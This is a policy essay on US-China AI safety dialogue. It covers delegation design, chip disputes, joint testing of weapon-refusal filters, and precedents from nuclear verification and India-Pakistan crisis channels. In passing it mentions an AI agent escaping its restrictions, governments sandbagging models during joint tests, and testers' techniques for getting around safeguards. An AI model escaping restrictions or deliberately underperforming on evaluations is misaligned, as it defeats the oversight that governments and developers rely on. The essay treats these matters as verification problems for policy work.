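Asia Society suggests another way into nuclear subjects, which is to start with the risk that an AI model helps a third party build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Neither government wants this to happen, and both have listed the risk in official documents. Cyber operations are a harder place to start, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and stealing American technology. This slightly complicates the governments' present plans, since the alert channel was prompted mostly by cyber incidents. Talks on nuclear misuse would need limits, because a good test of whether a model can help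 design a weapon contains weapons knowledge. Experts could discuss how they run such a test without sharing the questions.

### Chips

Chinese officials have reason to want American chip restrictions on the agenda, because the restrictions limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. China's foreign ministry recorded a protest about them in its account of the Geneva talks. To Beijing, it looks inconsistent for the United States to ask for China's help in making a technology safe while trying to keep the best version of it out of China.

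Other disputes have arisen since. Before the May summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training other models on their answers, according to Fudan University's centre. In July, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further, Asia Times reported.

A related dispute is over access to AI systems. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a system's safety without examining it. Asia Society thinks officials in Washington could easily take this as a demand for American technology. Triolo calls giving China access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the question off the agenda for that reason.

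The case for leaving chips out is mainly practical. The two governments have opposed interests on chips and fairly similar ones on runaway agents, and if a dialogue covers both, chips will take up the time. Even McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, agrees that the safety talks should not cover chips. The New York talks in September did not include them, as Stanciuc reported.

The arrangement has survived one test. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump and spoke about AI safety. But Xi was hosting a regional summit and wanted to keep the trade truce, so he had other reasons not to cancel. Lower-level talks might be easier to cancel.

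Beijing will also want something in return for leaving chips out of the talks. The fairest offer is a promise that Washington will not use the safety talks to slow Chinese AI. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this, but McGuire's proposal would rule it out.

### American objections to talking at all

Some Americans worry that talks will slow the United States while it is ahead in AI. At the September summit that produced the dialogue, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* argues more generally that Washington should not give up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains.

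An exchange without commitments mostly avoids this objection because it does not oblige American companies to do anything. But if American experts explain a good method for keeping AI agents under control, a Chinese company might use it to release a stronger agent sooner. Whether that is bad depends on the agent. If the company would otherwise have released it without the method, sharing the method probably makes Americans safer.

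Others worry that talks will raise China's standing. Beijing is promoting its own institutions for governing AI, including a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Asia Society expects this effort to shape any bilateral dialogue. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. The talks therefore give Beijing something to publicize, but the harm seems small, and prestige can help sustain an agreement, as it did with the Soviet navy and the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

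### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's main argument is about who takes part in the talks more than what they discuss. It finds that in both countries, the officials who can test an AI model are not the ones with authority, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap".

| What the talks need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to test models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes |
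| Power over developers | No agency approves releases, but the Commerce Department can restrict exports | Cyberspace Administration of China, which clears generative AI services |
| Protection of networks | Office of the National Cyber Director; the cybersecurity agency CISA; the National Security Agency | Ministry of Public Security; Ministry of State Security |
| Military knowledge | Pentagon | People's Liberation Army |
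| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Access to the president | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and several vice premiers |

On the American side, CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it examine theirs, but it cannot stop a release. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order.

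Export controls did stop a model that month. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an order restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. In response, Anthropic withdrew the model from public use, and the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. The strongest power Washington has used on a frontier model therefore belongs to export control officials, but both governments have kept export controls out of the talks.

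China's AI testers are further from power than CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 and looks like CAISI's obvious partner, is a network of existing institutes, some of which test models, but it does no testing itself. The Cyberspace Administration has authority over AI companies, but it mainly controls online content and data. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but, in Asia Society's view, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct other government bodies.

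Suppose a Chinese minister tells an American minister that no Chinese model can break into a military network unaided. The American minister would not know whether to believe the claim. A tester from CAISI could ask which tasks the model attempted, how many tries it had and whether it could use the internet. The tester could tell fairly quickly from the answers whether anyone had run a serious test, but could not promise anything in return.

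Asia Society thinks both countries need new institutions to close the gap, and expects the talks to take at least one or two years to produce a working structure. That structure would be useful, but the talks need not wait for it. A well-chosen delegation can combine skill and authority even when no single agency has both, if a working group from several agencies supports it at home, as one did for the American commissioner in the 1970s.

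### Putting trade officials in charge

In both governments, the people in charge of trade talks are also in charge of AI talks, but only the American side runs the talks through a finance ministry. China's He Lifeng is a vice premier who oversees finance, domestic commerce and the trade negotiations with Washington, and the Chinese commerce ministry has announced the results.

This has advantages. Bessent and He know each other, can reach their presidents, and were on their eighth round of talks by September. Trade also gives both governments a reason to keep meeting. A new AI body with its own ministers might have waited months for its first meeting.

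But the arrangement ties the AI talks to the trade calendar. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks may lose their forum. The arrangement also somewhat weakens the exclusion of chips, because the same two men handle trade disputes in the same building, perhaps on the same afternoon. Either could be tempted to offer a tariff concession in return for a promise on AI, the kind of bargain MacCarthy and Schonander want to prevent.

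Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has the right staff. The Treasury does not normally have a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small team to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a seat. He Lifeng's position is weaker in one respect, because he cannot simply order cyberspace or science and technology officials to produce test results. The Cyberspace Administration answers to a Communist Party commission in which Cai Qi holds a post, and another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology.

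MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai. He would have more authority over the cyberspace system, but his presence would make the meeting more political, and the Americans would need to send someone of similar standing.

### A workable delegation

Six seats on each side would cover the subjects without turning the meeting into a conference.

- A political head: Bessent and He for now. They should open and close the main sessions, take disputes to their presidents and otherwise leave the room.
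- A working chair, who runs the sessions and keeps the record between them. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability and the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control are the natural homes. Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach suits talks about commercial models, and it may be right about rules for releasing them. For incidents and nuclear risks, these are the officials who know the subject. The American chair should be a career official, since a political appointee would leave with the administration.
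- A model tester, from CAISI and from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. The tester can judge whether the other side's account of a test is plausible. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has the skills, but Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.
- A specialist in nuclear misuse. The NNSA and the American national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for this risk under top-secret conditions since April 2024. Beijing would have to choose an equivalent, and its choice would show how seriously it took the subject.
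- An official who can act on networks and companies at home: somebody from CISA or the National Cyber Director's office, and somebody from the Cyberspace Administration. The Chinese seat matters more than it looks, because it connects the talks to the part of the system that He does not run.
- A serving officer who has worked in missile warning or nuclear command. Without one, nobody present can explain what an intrusion into a warning network would look like to the people on duty.

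Export control officials should not attend, so that nobody can use the talks to settle a chip dispute. The National Security Agency and China's Ministry of State Security should probably not attend either, at least at first, because each would treat the other's presence as an attempt to collect intelligence. The two agencies can brief their delegations beforehand.

Company experts know the models best, but they compete with one another and have no authority to speak for a government. They can be on call by phone instead of joining the delegation. If a Chinese tester asks how an escaped American agent got past its restrictions, the CAISI official can call the company during a break, find out what it is willing to disclose, and answer when the talks resume.

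## Letting technical experts work together

A delegation can ask how the other side tests its AI models, but it may struggle to judge the answer. Two governments might both report that a model "passed" a test even though one gave its testers an afternoon and the other gave them a month. Specialists who run a test together can settle whether a measurement method works, what procedure to follow, and whether a safeguard does what its owner claims. Their governments still have to decide whether to accept the method and what to do about a bad result.

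### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not specify how to measure their yield, and each side accused the other of cheating. By the mid-1980s, about 160 of these accusations were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a Los Alamos Science round table of American participants.

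The Soviets wanted to measure tests from a distance with seismometers, while the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. The Americans considered this more accurate, but it meant letting foreign technicians work beside a nuclear device. Don Eilers of Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, recalled a year and a half of sessions in which the delegations basically looked at one another across the table.

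According to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*, the American and Soviet governments sent senior weapons scientists to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the question by experiment. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each country would explode a device at its own test site and both would measure the explosion. The scientists first compared their measurements of rock samples, because the speed of a shock wave depends on the rock it travels through. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The two sides' readings agreed well both times.

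Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, analysed forty explosions and found an uncertainty of roughly 26% in CORRTEX measurements of yields above 40 kilotons. At the treaty limit, that is plus or minus 39 kilotons, so a single reading could not prove a small violation. But once both sides trusted the instrument, they could argue about its margin of error instead of whether the method worked.

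A cable that close to a bomb could also pick up secrets about its design. Engineers from both sides spent much of the next two years designing devices to block signals that could reveal those secrets. The concern was reasonable, because Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had shipped to Nevada two oscilloscopes that exceeded what the agreement allowed and were fast enough to record classified data. Eilers thought Mikhailov only wanted to show off Soviet technology.

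The treaty came into force in 1990, and Soviet scientists measured an American test under it in 1992. The experiment probably helped, but President Reagan already wanted the treaty ratified. The White House declared its "preferred method" a success on the day of the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988). Advance notice of tests and the presence of foreigners at the sites remained political problems that measurement could not solve.

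Mikhailov thought the main result was the chance to get to know American physicists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and he told Eilers it made a big difference that he could now associate faces with those cities.

### Securing Russian plutonium and uranium

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, U.S. officials worried that thieves would steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium from Russian sites. Congress provided money, but talks between the governments on protecting the material stalled. The Pentagon wanted to spend the money in the United States, and Russian officials would not admit they had a problem. Work on a planned storage site stopped in December 1993.

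Meanwhile, scientists from Los Alamos had started basic physics projects with Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviets developed their first atomic bomb. In September 1993 they jointly tested a Russian generator that uses explosives to produce huge electric currents. Los Alamos paid only for finished work, which made it harder for critics in Washington to claim that the Russians were misusing the money.

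These contacts proved useful in spring 1994, when the US Energy Department agreed to fund a laboratory project on securing nuclear material. A Los Alamos physicist telephoned a colleague at Arzamas-16, who got Moscow's approval within a weekend. The laboratory directors signed contracts in June, and by January 1995 they had a working demonstration of a computerised system for guarding and counting nuclear material, using half Russian and half American equipment.

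The scientists also got the Russians to admit that plutonium theft by insiders was a problem, which the diplomats had not managed to do. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, asked his Russian counterpart how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. The Russian said first that it couldn't happen, then that the consequences would be grave, and finally, "It's a problem." This came more than two years after Hecker first raised the subject. The Russians had strong fences and a vast system of paper records, but nobody checked the records, and plants sometimes lost track of spare plutonium.

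The programme grew from one Russian institute in 1994 to eight by 1996, and the Energy Department took over the stalled government programme to run it in the same way. These figures show that the method spread, but they don't measure how many thefts it prevented, and the account comes from the Americans who ran the programme. Still, the need was clear at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where the visitors found a reactor with a lot of highly enriched uranium and a guard without a rifle.

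Cooperation later declined with the wider relationship. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) reports that Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research with the United States in 2016. The paper also supports starting technical work early, because governments may lose interest before it is finished. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to develop a way to inspect surplus weapons material without exposing secrets. The scientists did not demonstrate a prototype that satisfied both countries' security officials until 2010, long after the governments had lost interest.

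### The exchange with China and the Cox report

The American weapons laboratories began a smaller exchange with China in the mid-1990s. Under the rules Prindle (1998) describes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, each side contributed work and equipment, and no American money went to China. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw the exchange. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons.

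In summer 1998, the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarms and software. The two sides also held a workshop on export controls, and 18 scientists travelled 28 hours from CAEP's main site to attend it.

The Americans also proposed comparing seismic signals from mines, so that analysts would not mistake mining blasts for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might help outsiders work out the power of past explosions. Data about mines can therefore be sensitive if it helps outsiders interpret records they already hold.

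The exchange ended after a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, investigated technology losses to China. In a report released in classified form in January 1999 and publicly that May, the committee accused China of stealing nuclear warhead designs. According to *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, by Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory, the committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists were meeting without proper controls. Di Capua replied that elaborate controls had existed from the start.

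The espionage charge was partly right. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, and said the contacts could help with safety and nonproliferation.

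The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling nuclear information. The Justice Department never charged him with espionage (Congressional Research Service, 2000). None of this shows that the exchange caused the leak, but some laboratory visits may not have been safe. Government auditors had warned in 1988 that scientists from China and other sensitive countries were visiting without appropriate security controls.

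In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) explains why the weapons laboratories never resumed the exchange. In 2004 China's General Qian Shaojun asked for an American letter stating that the past work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, because even their friends and relatives believed their achievements were stolen. The two governments might have avoided the dispute over the letter if they had recorded the benefits to each side during the exchange.

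Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker believes CAEP's sites benefited indirectly, but he can't be sure because the Americans had lost contact with them.

### ABACC, a permanent inspection agency

Argentina and Brazil went further than any of these projects. Both had enrichment programmes outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries under an agreement signed the same year.

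ABACC works because both governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, so inspectors have a clear rule to check against. They can weigh uranium, seal its container and measure it again the next year. It also helped that both countries had recently returned to civilian rule and that neither had nuclear weapons to hide.

The United States and China lack nearly all of these conditions for AI. Both want powerful models, including for their armed forces, and they have not agreed on any use to give up. An inspector who seals one copy of a model cannot know whether there are others. Private companies own most of the models, and there is no equivalent of the IAEA to check the inspectors' work. A permanent AI inspectorate is therefore a poor goal for the present talks, but regular joint work on methods is realistic.

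### What AI specialists could share

The table lists possible exchanges, roughly from least to most revealing. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

| Exchange | What it could reveal | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | What a government tests for, and what it has overlooked | Share procedures and scoring rules, but no dangerous questions |
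| Incident reports | Weak points in a company's controls | Wait until the company has repaired the flaw, unless the danger is urgent |
| Safeguards against help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Which details experts consider most useful to a bomb-maker | Explain how to build and test a filter, but keep its list of warning signs secret |
| Security of model weights | The defences a thief would have to beat | Discuss general standards, not a company's own layout |
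| Results on actual models | What a rival's best system can do | Begin with harmless tests of released models |

Limits on what experts share matter more than the order in which they share it. For example, a detailed incident report could reveal more than a single test score, and companies already publish many scores.

Safeguards against nuclear misuse are especially hard to test. An AI company may not know which facts would most help someone build a bomb, and the government experts who do know cannot put classified information in an ordinary test.

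The top-secret tests that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs on Anthropic's models get around this. Asia Society reports that this work also produced classifiers, software that sorts conversations and can flag those in which a user seems to want help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum is the channel for sharing the method with other developers. The NNSA can therefore already share some of its method without revealing its secrets, although sharing with American companies is much easier than sharing with Beijing.

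China has no obvious counterpart. Asia Society finds that Chinese testing bodies seem to lack the relationships needed to test models under classified conditions. The nearest counterpart might be a joint team from CAEP, which has the weapons knowledge, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Beijing would have to create that team, and Washington would have to accept CAEP, the institute at the centre of the 1999 quarrel.

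### A worked exchange

The two governments could start with a harmless subject that stands in for nuclear weapons, such as blue cheese. Each side would build a filter to stop its model from helping anyone make blue cheese while still allowing questions about nutrition, cheese shops and other cheeses. A nuclear filter must similarly block help with building a bomb while allowing a student's question about reactors.

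1. The two teams agree on 400 questions, in English and Chinese. The models should refuse 200 and answer the other 200. Each team also writes 50 extra questions and keeps them sealed, so that nobody can train a model on them.
2. They fix the conditions, including how many times a tester may rephrase a question, whether the model can search the internet, and what counts as a useful answer.
3. Each team runs the test on its own model and its own computers while observers from the other side watch the procedure. They open the sealed questions that morning.
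4. The teams exchange the written answers and mark each other's. They don't exchange weights or the filter's code.
5. They look for the cause of any disagreement, correct the procedure and run it again.
6. Each government then uses the improved procedure at home, with real nuclear questions that it doesn't show to the other.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Americans report that their model refused 196 of the 200 forbidden questions, and the Chinese report 184. When the teams mark each other's answers, they find that the Americans counted an answer as a refusal if the model stopped halfway through the recipe, while the Chinese counted it as a failure. Under the Chinese rule, 18 of the American refusals become failures, so the American score falls to 178 and the Chinese model looks safer. Two governments comparing only their final scores would have wrongly concluded that the American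 model was safer.

The teams would also learn that a good score proves little. If a model refuses all 200 forbidden questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the statistical "rule of three". A more skilled tester might get the model to fail more often. The cable in Nevada could read too high or too low, but a failed attempt to get dangerous help from a model shows only that those testers did not get it.

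### Leaks and cheating

Even the cheese test could leak information. The speed of the answers gives clues to a model's size and the chips it runs on. Borderline refusals show how a company builds its filters, which could help someone get past the real ones. If the testers use their best tricks for getting around safeguards, the observers learn those tricks.

The teams should limit what information leaves the room, as the engineers did with the cables. They could exchange plain text the next day, without timings or the model's internal scores, and use only tricks that researchers have already published. Security officials should review the items in the plan both individually and in combination, because an answer that is harmless alone may reveal something when combined with what the other side already knows.

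Cheating would be fairly easy. A government could test a specially prepared model, or make a strong one perform badly so that its rival underestimates it. Observers watching a screen cannot tell which model is running. For the first round, both sides could use models whose weights are already public, so that each could download the other's model and repeat the test. They could also swap the cheese filters, since these protect nothing.

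This would make for an honest comparison of methods, but it would not show that either government protects its best models, because a company could have an excellent cheese filter and no nuclear filter. The sixth step, like the fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems, depends on each government doing the work because it wants the result.

### Whether exchanges hand over capability

Critics can make a good case from the nuclear record. Hecker writes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American weapons than about how American laboratories trained people and did research. CAEP later rebuilt itself as a modern scientific laboratory, apparently on the American model. If so, a visitor could learn something valuable without seeing any secrets. AI testers could similarly learn how a good evaluation team works, and a developer who can find a model's weaknesses can fix them and build a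 stronger model.

Safety equipment can have the same effect. In the early 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American officials refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These locks make an unauthorised explosion less likely, but a government that trusts them may feel able to keep more weapons ready to fire.

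Hecker replies that isolation did not stop China. CAEP kept working with Russian weapons institutes and modernised anyway, while the United States lost one of its few ways to observe the Chinese programme. Hecker helped create the exchange, so he has a reason to defend it, and nobody can know how fast China would have advanced with more American contact or less. But the Americans did learn things of military value. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what they saw of the rock and tunnels at China's test site later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

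That reply is convincing for some AI exchanges and weak for others. Washington should assume that Chinese developers will use whatever it shares as well as they can, and share only what it would still be glad to have shared. A better way to stop models from helping terrorists build a bomb passes this test, even if it also makes Chinese models more attractive to customers. A technique that mainly makes agents more reliable at long tasks should not be shared, because it would also make them more useful to an army. Beijing should apply the same test to what it shares with Washington.

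## Keeping the mechanism going when relations worsen

Governments often cancel talks to punish each other, usually over something unrelated to the talks. Cancelling is an easy way to show anger, because nobody gets hurt and the talks can restart later. But it leaves the two governments without a channel during a quarrel, when each is most likely to misread the other.

India and Pakistan are the best test of which channels last. Both have nuclear weapons, they have fought several wars, and they regularly break off most other contacts. Yet on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after their worst fighting in decades, they exchanged lists of their nuclear sites, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). India's state broadcaster reported that it was the 35th exchange in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan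 exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026).

### The lists of nuclear sites

The exchange grew out of fears that followed Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that in 1983 a leading Pakistani nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed an agreement three years later.

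The agreement has only three articles, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988). Neither country may take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. Each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations on 1 January every year, and whenever there is a change. The text has no clause on suspension or withdrawal and sets up no body to discuss problems. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India suspected that this would lead to inspections, and Pakistan dropped it to finish the text.

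The lists of nuclear sites are vague, which limits their use for planning an air strike. The 1999 lists, the only ones that are public, give coordinates in degrees and minutes without seconds. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. The largest such circle covers 113 square kilometres, about three-quarters of the land area of Washington, DC. Each government also decides which sites to list.

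Critics say the agreement is symbolic, because fear of retaliation already prevents attacks and satellites can find the sites. Mehmood replies that it has let both countries keep the air defences around their sites at a lower state of alert, and that commanders now need political permission to attack a site. These claims are plausible but mostly inferred, because both countries keep their military plans secret.

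*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) credits the agreement's long life to its narrow focus and modest goals, and warns against widening it. In 1994 and again in 1998, India tried to extend it to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused, partly because it relies on threatening such targets to deter India's stronger army.

### Missile notices and the military hotline

A second agreement, from October 2005, covers missile tests. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test a ballistic missile. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and embassies on a one-paragraph form, and both sides keep it confidential. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the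 border, and impact areas at least 75 kilometres. The two governments are supposed to review the agreement every year, and either can withdraw on six months' notice. The Arms Control Association pointed out soon after the signing that the agreement does not apply to cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can manoeuvre.

In 1990, India and Pakistan agreed to re-establish the military hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), based on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, notes that the line has gone silent in some past crises, when each side feared that the other would use it to deceive.

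### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022, during routine maintenance, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It was unarmed and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing no one. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next evening, but India did not confirm it until 11 March.

Pakistan says India did not use the hotline. India has neither disputed nor explained this, according to Deccan Herald's *A broken arrow raises serious questions*. However, an unnamed Indian source claimed that India had told Pakistan before the press conference, but would not say when or at what level. CASS's *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from a Pakistani think tank, rejects that claim. The silence is hard to excuse on technical grounds, since a retired Indian air vice marshal quoted in APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a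 Lesson for Indian Communications* thought the head of the air force would have known about the launch within five minutes.

A call would probably have come too late to affect Pakistan's decisions during the flight, because the missile flew at more than twice the speed of sound and was in the air for only minutes. A call would still have helped over the next two days, while Pakistan was working out whether the launch was an accident, a test of its air defences or the act of a rogue officer.

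The written agreements did not help much either. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) contrasts the delay with the notice that the 2005 agreement requires, but that agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, not the accidental launch of a cruise missile. A 1991 agreement on airspace did apply. It requires a country to investigate an accidental violation promptly and tell the other air force the results "without delay" (Bukhari and Javed, *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*). India could argue that it complied, because the duty is to report the results of an investigation. A better rule would require a country to report the event first and the results later.

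Pakistan had sensible questions, such as whether India keeps missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also demanded a joint investigation, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022). India held its own inquiry. That August, Kadidal (2022) reported that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the air force had dismissed them. Pakistani officers had no regular joint body in which to ask their questions, partly because India had refused the clause on regular contacts in 1988. Mehmood now recommends that the two governments create a consultative commission, though for disputes about the 1988 agreement rather than for accidents in general.

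Pakistan did not retaliate, but Kimball notes that the circumstances were favourable. Relations were fairly calm, and the missile hit no military targets. Three years later, India deliberately fired the same type of missile at Pakistan, and an accidental launch that week would have looked like part of the attack.

### Four days of fighting in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries then fought with missiles, drones and artillery until 10 May.

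The agreement on nuclear sites appears to have held. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found minimal evidence for them, and the Indian Air Force denied it. India may have spared nuclear sites for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation or radioactive fallout.

India hit Nur Khan, an air base just over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan could have read this as preparation for an attack on its nuclear command. The 1988 agreement protects reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but not air bases or command offices, so India could strike close to the most sensitive part of Pakistan's forces without breaking its promise. The 2005 agreement covers only missile tests, so it did not apply to the ballistic missiles that Pakistan fired at Indian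 bases.

It is unclear how often the two armies used the hotline. Jacob (2025) reports in *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* that India's operations chief called his Pakistani counterpart at 1.30 a.m. on 7 May, just after the first strikes, to tell him what India had hit. According to The Independent, the two commanders first spoke directly on 10 May. McClafferty's interviewees said both sides used the line throughout. These accounts would be consistent if junior officers passed the earlier messages, but this is a guess.

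The accounts agree on how the fighting ended. India's foreign secretary, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said that Pakistan's commander called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and that they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. and speak again two days later. The hotline allowed the two sides to put a political decision into effect within 85 minutes, but it did not produce that decision. The United States had been pressing both governments, and Vice President JD Vance had called India's prime minister the day before. Pakistan thanked Washington for its help, while India insisted that the ceasefire was a bilateral arrangement.

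The army line also let India arrange a halt through two generals without appearing to negotiate, which a diplomatic channel would not have allowed. The Indian government had promised to punish Pakistan, and Jacob reports that it refused all political and diplomatic contact and would talk only through the operations chiefs.

### The channels that broke

China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan is the clearest recent case of a government cutting channels as punishment. On 5 August 2022 China cancelled three sets of military contacts with the United States: calls between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks, and meetings on safety at sea and in the air. It also suspended talks on climate, drugs and other subjects. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, the safety meetings in April and the commanders' calls in September.

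New START broke down more gradually. Washington and Moscow paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The treaty's commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session at the last minute. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection or commission meeting.

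In 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack, India placed a much older arrangement with Pakistan, the Indus Waters Treaty, "in abeyance". The 1960 treaty, brokered by the World Bank, divides the rivers that the two countries share and has its own standing commission. It had survived all their wars since it was signed.

| Subject | Legal basis | Who runs it | Publicity | Trigger of suspension | Length of gap |
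|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site lists, India-Pakistan | Ratified agreement, 1988 | Foreign ministries | Exchange announced, lists secret | None | None since 1992 |
| Missile test notices, India-Pakistan | Signed agreement, 2005 | Foreign ministries | Notices confidential | None known | None known |
| Military hotline, India-Pakistan | Decision of 1990 to re-establish it | Army operations chiefs | Low, except for ceasefires | Never formally suspended | Apparently unused in March 2022 |
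| Missile launch notices, US-Russia | Agreement, 1988 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Low | None | None known |
| Military talks, US-China | Agreement of 1998 for the maritime talks; custom for the rest | Defence ministries | High | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 17 to 25 months |
| New START inspections | Treaty, 2010 | Military inspectors | Totals published | Pandemic, then the war in Ukraine | March 2020 to expiry |
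| New START commission | Treaty, 2010 | Diplomats and officers | Discussions private | War in Ukraine | October 2021 to expiry |
| Indus waters, India-Pakistan | Treaty, 1960 | Water commissioners | High | Pahalgam attack | Began April 2025 |

### What the survivors have in common

Eight cases cannot prove much, but they count against some popular explanations of why mechanisms survive. A strong legal basis did not protect New START or the water treaty. Private discussions did not save the New START commission, while India and Pakistan still exchange lists every year even though they announce it publicly. Political leaders cancelled the US-Chinese maritime talks even though military professionals ran them.

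The surviving channels need very little contact, since an official only has to hand over an envelope or an operator send a form. But an inspection requires people to fly to the other capital, shake hands in front of cameras and let foreign officers onto a missile base. By late 2022, Ukraine was also attacking Russian bomber bases that American inspectors had the right to visit.

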